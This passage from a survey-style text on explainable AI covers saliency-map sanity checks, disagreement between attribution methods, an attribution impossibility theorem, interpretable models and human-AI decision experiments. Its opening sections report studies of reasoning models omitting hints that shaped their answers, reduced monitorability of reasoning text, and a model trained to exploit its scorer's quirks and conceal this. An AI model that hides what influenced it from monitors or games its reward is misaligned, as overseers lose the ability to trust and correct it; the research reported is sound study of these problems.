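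In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something important. They gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. When a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

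These percentages would be misleading as a general measure of honesty. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so the experiment tests the kind of influence that is easiest to leave out of written reasoning. Later in 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used hints that were hard to decode and found that the models almost always wrote out the decoding. Written reasoning therefore seems most informative about steps that a model can't complete without writing them out. A model could apply a prejudice against certain postcodes without any such steps, so the prejudice could easily go unmentioned.

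Developers rely on a model's reasoning text to catch misbehaviour, and they have people or other programs monitor it. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is less informative to monitors.

### How much of a network anyone needs to understand

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders. The team had tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples, but a linear classifier trained directly on the activations did better. That classifier takes far less compute and is essentially the one Kim and colleagues had used eight years earlier to find concept vectors.

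The comparison is fair for that task, but it favours the older method because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had examples of it. The main attraction of sparse autoencoders is that they might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, which is harder to test. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known quirks in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. A feature for these quirks was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. Suppressing the group of related features cut the probability that the model would begin an unrequested extra verse, which exploits one of the quirks, from about 48% to 12%. However, Lindsey and colleagues knew what the model was hiding before they looked, so the study is limited evidence that the method can find unexpected concepts.

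Neel Nanda, who had reverse-engineered the addition network, leads the DeepMind team. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that researchers should choose problems where they can measure whether interpretability helps, and try the simplest method first. A partial account of a network can be enough to help. An engineer who finds that a network responds to the technicians' label can remove the label and retrain the network without knowing what the other units do.

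Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that if researchers understood how a model works, they could predict what it will do in situations they can't test, whereas a tool that passes today's tests may fail on a different model. Gao and colleagues have also tried to make the goal easier to reach by training language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. For simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a piece of text in a computer program, the mechanisms in these models were small enough to draw. However, the models are much less efficient than ordinary ones, and nobody has reverse-engineered a commercial language model in this way.

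Work published in July 2026 made partial accounts considerably more useful. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's internal state is disposed to make it say, now or later. For each layer it computes

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h,

where h is the state at that layer and h_final is the state from which the model chooses its output. The average covers a thousand prompts and all later positions in the text. It's a gradient, like a saliency map, but the averaging picks out what a state generally tends to make the model say, apart from its effect in one particular sentence.

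In one test, the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the technique works without access to Anthropic's systems.

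In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the directions that the lens identifies. When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Different states therefore controlled the model's report and its writing, and the same may be true of the model that claimed to have carried the 1.

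The lens works best for concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word, and Gurnee and colleagues call it approximate and incomplete. The part of the model's activity that it describes accounts for at most 10% of the variance in any layer, but swaps confined to that part changed the answer about twice as often as swaps in the rest. If a suspicious word appears in the lens, an engineer can intervene to find out whether it affects the output. An auditor learns much less from finding nothing suspicious, because the model may be using something that the lens can't show.

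## Whether an explanation is true of the model

Suppose the hospital's network responds to the label that technicians stuck on suspicious scans. A heatmap that highlights the label is then faithful, meaning that it is true of how the network computes its output, although it may puzzle a radiologist. A heatmap that highlights a nodule would be plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person, but false. Experts can judge by eye whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful, because an explanation that matches their own reasoning may describe what the network should have done instead of what it did.

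In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) treat faithfulness as depending only on the model, not on the world. They also point out a flaw in the common practice of checking an explanation against features that experts have marked as important. A match is evidence of faithfulness only if the network already uses the same features as the experts. For the hospital's network, this check would favour the misleading heatmap.

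Nobody has a list of a large network's true reasons to check an explanation against, so researchers have tested explanation methods indirectly. They have destroyed what a network has learned, compared methods with each other, and planted a shortcut in the training data.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone erases what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. In the first, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network memorised its training images well enough to get more than 95% of them right, but it could only guess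 on new ones. If a method produces the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map can't explain what the properly trained network learned about the relation between images and labels.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed substantially in both tests, but guided backpropagation maps did not. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient for each pixel but discards negative values when passing back through a ReLU, which gives crisp outlines. Its maps stayed almost the same when every weight in the network was random. With shuffled labels they changed somewhat, but still marked most of the digit in a picture of a 0. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's heatmap, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues then ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, and its output looked very similar to the maps that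 had failed.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once. The outline remains because, with a black baseline, a black background gets zero attribution whatever the weights are. In a handwritten digit, only the strokes can receive nonzero attributions, so the map will look like the digit even if the network is random, and someone who looks only at where the map is bright will learn more about the picture than about the model.

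Passing the tests proves little, since a method that turned the weights into random speckle would also pass. Failing them is more informative, but researchers dispute how much. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images. The researchers built pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to identify one or the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The method therefore carries some information about the model. But people mostly use it on ordinary photographs, where the 2018 tests found that its maps look much the same whether or not the network has been trained.

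The weight test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image network designed to be readable patch by patch, and reports that randomising the weights changed the maps a great deal.

### How often methods disagree

If two methods are meant to measure the same thing but rank the features behind a prediction differently, at most one ranking can be right. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often found conflicting results. One described a refused loan where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

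The data scientists didn't mind if the numbers differed, because the methods use different scales. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

|top(A, k) ∩ top(B, k)| / k.

Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign, or both.

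"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on several kinds of model and data. One model was a network that predicted COMPAS risk ratings from seven facts about a defendant. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings of those facts by importance were negatively correlated for some defendants, so facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. In a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs agreed on the identity and position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, applied to patches of a photograph, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of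 0.001 over single pixels.

Feature agreement was somewhat higher than the stricter measures on the COMPAS data, but this means little because any two lists of five features chosen from the same seven must share at least three. The score therefore can't fall below 0.6, and two random lists would score 0.71 on average.

Some of the conflict between explanation methods arises because they measure different things. Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures slopes, and the second measures something more like shares of the score. For the approved loan applicant, the slopes of 30 and 20 and the shares of 20 and 10 were all correct. Such disagreement is a problem only if users think the methods measure the same thing.

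Many people who work with machine learning apparently have no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of such explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

One response to the problem is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the goals of training, so developers can decide how much disagreement to accept. This could help if it leads to a simpler model, since most methods give correct answers for linear models. But agreement alone is weak evidence of faithfulness. Two methods that both multiply by the input tend to draw the same outline around a digit, even when the network has learned nothing.

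### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The students who saw LIME's explanations of the husky classifier were looking for a fault, and the shortcut, snow, was easy to see in the photographs. A hospital engineer may not know that a model has a fault, and may have no scan that shows it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

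They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They then confirmed that the network had learned the shortcut by adding it to images from other classes and counting how often the network's answer switched. They classed a model as faulty if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

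The attribution methods did fairly well on images that contained the tag. On a visual similarity scale where 1 means identical, the faulty hand model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. However, the sound model's maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal, even though that model ignored the tag. An engineer could easily mistake a sound model for a faulty one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

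Adebayo and colleagues then applied the methods to images without tags, as an engineer who had never thought of tags would. They compared the faulty model's maps with the sound model's and concluded that the methods gave no warning. Their similarity scores support this conclusion less clearly than the paper suggests. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity on hand X-rays was below 0.4, which is weak by the paper's own standard, so the maps did differ. But an engineer would have no sound model for comparison, and a map of an image without a tag can't reveal that the model relies on tags.

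They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, usually with some kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

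| What participants saw | Sound model, unwarned | Faulty model, unwarned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV helped somewhat, lowering the faulty model's rating by a point without changing the sound model's. But a rating of 3 would be unlikely to stop a hospital from installing a system. The training images made people equally lukewarm about both models.

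*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score methods in the same situation and argues that some of them may be effective after all. Even so, an engineer would be unwise to conclude that a model has no problems because its explanations show none. A developer can also deliberately build a model that misleads attribution methods.

### What attributions cannot reveal

These failures might only show that researchers need better attribution methods. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which appeared in *PNAS* in 2024, rules out improvement among methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. If φⱼ is the attribution of feature j for an input x, completeness means that

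Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where E[f(X)] is the model's average output over the baseline cases. The proof uses linearity in a narrow form. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then each feature must get the attribution it would get from its own function alone. For such a model, the two conditions together fix the answer:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)].

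The attribution depends on the function's value at xⱼ and its average over the baseline. The function's behavior just to the left or right of xⱼ doesn't affect the attribution.

Two banks that score applicants only on income can show the consequence. Let x be income in thousands of euros, and let the baseline be someone who earns €10,000. The first bank uses

f = (x − 10)/2,

and the second uses

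f = ReLU(x − 10) − 2 ReLU(x − 25),

which rises until €25,000 and then falls. The baseline applicant scores 0 at both banks. An applicant with €30,000 scores 10 at both, so every complete method must give her income 10 points at both. Now suppose that she earns €2,000 more. Her score rises to 11 at the first bank and falls to 8 at the second. If she wants to know whether a higher income would help, the attribution can't tell her.

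The theorem generalises this example. A user wants to choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near x, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls", and sees only the attribution. Specificity is the probability that the user accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user accepts the second when *that* is true, each calculated for the least favourable model. For every complete and linear method, and every rule the user might follow,

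specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of ½ each. Always answering "falls" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule that uses only the attribution can do better than these two.

The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the range of possible models is rich enough to include ones that follow any given pattern inside that neighbourhood and bend as needed outside it, as the second bank's formula bends at €25,000. ReLU networks meet this second condition once they are moderately large. Linear models don't, and their attributions are reliable.

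The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce such awkward models, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures outside the worst case. They prove that even for a simple class of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution can be wrong more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output depended noticeably on the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but all the methods were near chance on the images. These were small networks and pixel-level questions, so the experiments don't show that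 SHAP fails in every use, but they do shift the burden to people who use it for such questions to show that it works.

Gradients escape the theorem because they aren't complete. For a small enough change, the gradient always gives the right direction, as it does for both banks (+0.5 and −1). For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs. If the output can't change faster than some known rate L, then n random trials of one feature will detect a change of at least ε within a range δ with probability

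1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

without any false alarms. The cost grows quickly when features can act together. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, finding out with over 90% sensitivity whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 runs. That is affordable for a bank that wants to know whether its model uses postcodes. But the bank has to think of postcodes first, and the same was true of the tag on the X-rays.

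### The rationalisation objection

Some critics think post hoc explanation is flawed in principle. Boris Babic and colleagues have called it "fool's gold" because it offers reasons that need not be the model's actual ones and leaves people with a false impression of understanding. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, names this the rationalisation objection and gives it roughly the following form:

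1. A post hoc explanation consists of a second model that does not compute the same function as the original.
2. The second model is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives a different output from the original.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So post hoc explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

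The argument for the second premise is that a simple model that always matched the network could replace it.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. But the second is true only of explanations that offer a substitute for the model, as LIME does. "You would have got the loan with a guarantor" is far simpler than any credit model, yet it may be entirely true. It leaves out nearly everything about the model, but that doesn't make it false, and the bank can check it by running the model once. The objection therefore doesn't apply to counterfactual explanations as such, though they can mislead in other ways.

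Against the third premise, Fleisher argues that science gets understanding from models that are false in places. The ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas, and treats its molecules as if they didn't interact. Real molecules do interact, yet a student who learns the law understands gases better than before. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours by using a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces without sex. These falsehoods are idealisations, deliberate misrepresentations that help people see a pattern.

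Fleisher thinks that LIME's falsehoods do the same work in three ways:

- **Simplification.** A weighted sum of a few features is something a person can take in, and a deep network isn't.
- **Flagging.** The gas law sets the effect of molecular interactions to zero, which tells a competent reader that they hardly matter here. LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that hardly affect the answer.
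- **Focus.** The bat model leaves out things that really do affect bats, so that the long-term benefit of sharing stands out. LIME ignores the effects of large changes to an input, because small changes are usually more useful to the person asking.

He treats these as signs, not proof, that a misrepresentation is an idealisation, and says that explanations, like other scientific models, must also predict accurately before we can trust them. He grants that current methods may often fall short of this, partly because their results conflict so much. He concludes only that nothing rules out success in principle.

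### When a falsehood is harmless

Physicists can say where the gas law goes wrong and by how much. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the law predicts a pressure within half a percent of that given by the van der Waals equation, a more accurate formula that allows for interactions between molecules. In a quarter-litre container, the law gives about 98 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 61. An engineer who knows that the law's error is harmless in the larger container but serious in the smaller one can use the law safely.

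The same test works for the small loan model, f = 10a + 20ab, where a stands for an income, b for a guarantor, and 15 points are enough for a loan. LIME's equal-weight approximation was −5 + 20a + 10b. It is wrong by 5 points for every kind of applicant:

| Applicant | Real score | Approximate score | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −5 | Yes |
| Guarantor only | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Income only | 10 | 15 | No |
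| Both | 30 | 25 | Yes |

A falsehood in an explanation is harmless if correcting it would not change the answer to the question being asked, and people can rely on it if they have some way of checking that. When the approved applicant asks whether both of her advantages helped, the error does no harm, because they did. But the approximation cannot tell the applicant with only an income why the bank refused her, since it predicts that the bank would approve her.

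Fleisher's three signs don't provide such a check. Suppose an explanation of the bank's model gives the applicant's postcode a weight of zero when the postcode in fact raised her estimated risk. The explanation has all three signs: it is simpler than the model, it flags the postcode as unimportant, and it focuses on things she can change. The falsehood is still harmful. Flagging works in physics because readers of the gas law already know that molecules interact, so they don't take the zero literally. The applicant has no such knowledge, so she can't tell whether the zero means that her postcode had no influence, that its influence was too small to show, or that the explanation is wrong.

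Fleisher answers the worry about checking by saying that scientists are in a similar position, because they know bat evolution only through their models. But someone explaining a network is in a much better position than a biologist, who can't rerun evolution with a different population. A bank can change a postcode and recompute the score in a fraction of a second. Fleisher is therefore right that an explanation can be false in places and still help someone understand, and a bank has little excuse for giving out explanations without checking them against the model.

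### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use inherently interpretable models instead. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent it.

Her main example is the prediction of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica approximated the secret COMPAS program with a simpler statistical model and concluded that its scores depended on race. Rudin argues that their approximation misrepresented how COMPAS uses age, and that the evidence for a direct dependence on race is weak once this is corrected. If she is right, a harmful falsehood in an explanation led to a serious accusation. (ProPublica's other finding, that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk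 much more often than white ones, doesn't depend on the approximation.)

Rudin's alternative is a list of rules that a computer found by searching the data:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
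4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. A defendant can check the rules without help and see whether the court miscounted his offences. He can also object that the first rule counts his sex and age against him regardless of what he has done, an objection he could not make to a secret score.

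Her general argument starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. If L(f) is a model's error and f* is the best model available, the set

{f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

contains every model that is nearly as good. Researchers call it the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Rudin argues that if the set is large, it will often contain a model that people can read. This is a reason to search and not a guarantee, because a large set could consist entirely of unreadable models. Searching can also be hard, since finding the best short list of rules takes far more computation than fitting an ordinary model of the same size.

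*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concludes from the same fact that when features are closely correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it ranks every pair. Suppose that salary and rent rise and fall together. One accurate model may rely mainly on salary, and another, just as accurate, mainly on rent. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change if retraining replaces one model with the other, while a ranking that stays the same will be false of one of them. The bank can avoid this only by not ranking the two features against each other. The core proof takes four lines and has been verified by the proof-checking program Lean. The result counts against treating an explanation as a lasting fact about borrowers, even if it is faithful to the model in use today. This applies to readable models as well, since the bank could have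 picked a different, equally accurate one.

For tables of meaningful facts, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on Florida defendants, while a linear model using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. In credit scoring, Rudin's own group found that a readable model predicted default about as well as the black boxes they tried. Part of the reason is that these outcomes are hard to predict from the available facts by any method, so a more complex model can add little accuracy. But a difference of one percentage point can still matter to a bank with a million customers, and similar results on a few datasets can't show that readable models are always as accurate.

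The argument doesn't carry over easily to images and language. Fleisher notes that many developers see a substantial gain in accuracy from deep networks in visual recognition and translation. In an extreme case, Nielsen's readable digit classifier, which was based on average darkness, got most of the digits wrong. A readable rule can use the number of prior offences because that number means something by itself. The brightness of a single pixel doesn't, so a model has to do most of its processing to turn pixels into meaningful parts before it can apply readable rules.

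Rudin and her colleagues have tried to get around this with networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. To identify a bird, such a network might compare its head with one training photograph and its wing with another, then add up the similarities. A person can follow the sum, but the similarities themselves come from many layers of ordinary network, so that earlier step is still opaque. Language models are even harder to understand. People can follow even OpenAI's models with nearly all their weights at zero only on simple tasks.

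The bank should try a readable model first and justify using any other kind, because its inputs already mean something to people and the applicant is entitled to reasons. The hospital has no comparable option for its scans, because a model that a radiologist could follow line by line would probably miss more tumours. If it keeps the network, it has to test explanations against the network's behaviour, for instance by covering the technicians' label and running the scan again.

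## Whether explanations help people decide better

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help the person reading it make a better decision. If a heatmap correctly marks the patch of lung that a network responded to, the radiologist still has to work out whether the network is right about the tumour. To find out whether explanations help with this, researchers have to give people decisions to make and count their mistakes.

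### How the experiments work

A complete experiment compares four results on the same kind of cases:

- a person alone
- the model alone
- a person who sees the model's advice
- a person who sees the advice and an explanation of it

Comparing people who get a model's advice with an explanation to people who get the same advice without one isolates the effect of the explanation, if participants are randomly assigned. A comparison with people who work without the model can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Comparing people's accuracy with the model's own shows whether involving a person made the decisions more accurate.

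*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) re-examines earlier experiments in which advice with explanations had seemed to help. The table shows three of them.

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing someone's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

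People did better with explained advice than alone in all three, but they would have done better still by accepting every answer the model gave.

An increase in accuracy doesn't even show that people have become better at judging advice. On a yes-or-no task,

accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)(1 − w),

where p is the share of cases the model gets right, r is how often people follow its right advice, and w is how often they follow its wrong advice. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time, and a display makes people follow it 10 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. They gain 7 points on the cases it gets right and lose 3 on the others, so their accuracy rises by 4 points although they can't tell good advice from bad any better than before. For that, the gap between r and w has to grow.

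Many researchers have asked participants whether they trust the model or like the explanation, which is easier than measuring how well they decide. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, object that trust is an attitude, while reliance is something people do. A person may trust a system because it tends to agree with her, or distrust one that her job requires her to use. The flawed husky-and-wolf classifier showed that more trust is not always better. Satisfaction can also be misleading. When Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared several ways of presenting advice in 2021, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following wrong advice.

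### A readable model of apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested readable models in four experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, with help from a linear model. The first experiment split 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and that showed either its weights and predicted price or only the predicted price. The fifth group had no model.

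Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed. Both formulas gave the same rounded predictions, so any difference between the groups that had a model came from how the researchers presented it. The explanation was also necessarily faithful, since the weights were the model.

For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who could read the model's two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow the model more closely than people who used an eight-feature model with its formula hidden. Following the model would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants.

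The last two apartments were odd, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could read the weights were less likely to correct these errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted them from the strange layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference almost disappeared.

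This result weakens Rudin's case for readable models a little, because a loan officer who can read every weight may still miss an unusual case. But the participants were members of the public, and a professional who used the same formula every day might cope better with the detail.

### Advice that becomes more persuasive

In the experiments that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the model was usually much better than the people, so the people could add little. For their own study of 1,626 participants, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as an average person. The participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test. Some saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw highlighted words or, for the logic questions, a written justification.

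People working with the model did better than people or the model alone on all three tasks, but explanations added no significant improvement over a plain confidence figure. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains in accuracy when it was right and the losses when it was wrong roughly cancelled out.

Bansal and colleagues tried to fix this by also highlighting the evidence for the other answer. In one version, they did so only when the model was unsure. This seemed to make people more sceptical at the right moments, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. Some of the explanations they tested came from human experts, so better explanations would not obviously have helped.

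Crowd workers judging beer reviews have little at stake. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease were as causes. Each clinician saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. One biased model favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-rays, which for the biased models marked regions irrelevant to the diagnosis.

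On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the advice changed this, in percentage points.

| Model | Advice only | Advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who saw the heatmaps did nine points worse than they did alone, but they should have done about as well if the heatmaps had exposed the bias. The heatmaps may have helped slightly, though the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. The study used an online questionnaire, whereas clinicians on a hospital ward can examine the patient and order more tests. Still, hospitals usually plan to give clinicians the same kind of explanation, a picture showing which parts of the image the network relied on, and it wasn't enough for most clinicians in the study.

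### What DARPA's teams concluded

By the end of DARPA's programme, its teams had run user tests with about 12,700 people. The organisers drew more favourable conclusions than these studies suggest. They reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, and that explanations improved performance if the task was hard enough for people to need help, although the effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse. They found explanations most useful when the system was wrong, especially in unusual cases.

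Like other measures of satisfaction, the finding about preferences doesn't show that people decided better. The finding about wrong answers conflicts with the apartment experiments, where readable weights did harm specifically in the unusual cases. Both may be correct, because the teams built different systems and tested them on their own tasks, and each general conclusion rested on only a few teams. DARPA's results are better evidence that explanations can help than that they usually do.

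### Combining the results

A meta-analysis combines many experiments by converting their results to a common scale. The usual measure in this field is Hedges' g,

g = J × (M₁ − M₂)/s,

where M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of two groups and s is the typical spread of individual scores. J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. Suppose radiologists who see explanations get 83% of scans right, those who see only the advice get 80%, and individual scores vary by about 10 points. Then g is about 0.3. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

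The most direct evidence is in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022). It combines 11 comparisons, with 999 observations, between people who saw advice with an explanation and people who saw the advice alone. The average difference was 0.07 in favour of explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, which rules out a large average benefit but not a small one. Results varied so much that the expected range for the true effect in a new experiment was −0.59 to 0.74.

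*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no detectable difference to either result.

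Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more than whether the AI's advice came with an explanation. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the same kind of participants classified birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with an AI that was again right 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. If so, explanations are least likely to help people who are bad at the task, who most need the advice.

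More recent evidence is somewhat more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. AI improved people's performance over working alone by more in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). On average, however, people working with AI still did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Vaccaro and colleagues call the result on explanations exploratory because they tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. Explanations may have helped because a language model's explanation often contains facts and arguments about the task itself. These can help someone find the right answer even if, like Claude's account of adding 36 and 59, they misdescribe how the model found it.

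### Learning from feedback

A radiologist who never sees her patients' biopsy results can't learn which heatmaps to distrust, and most experiments put their participants in the same position. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

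Berger and colleagues used the same baseline as the original, the better of the person alone and the AI alone. When people got explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did clearly worse than this baseline (g = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people got both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48), though the interval includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

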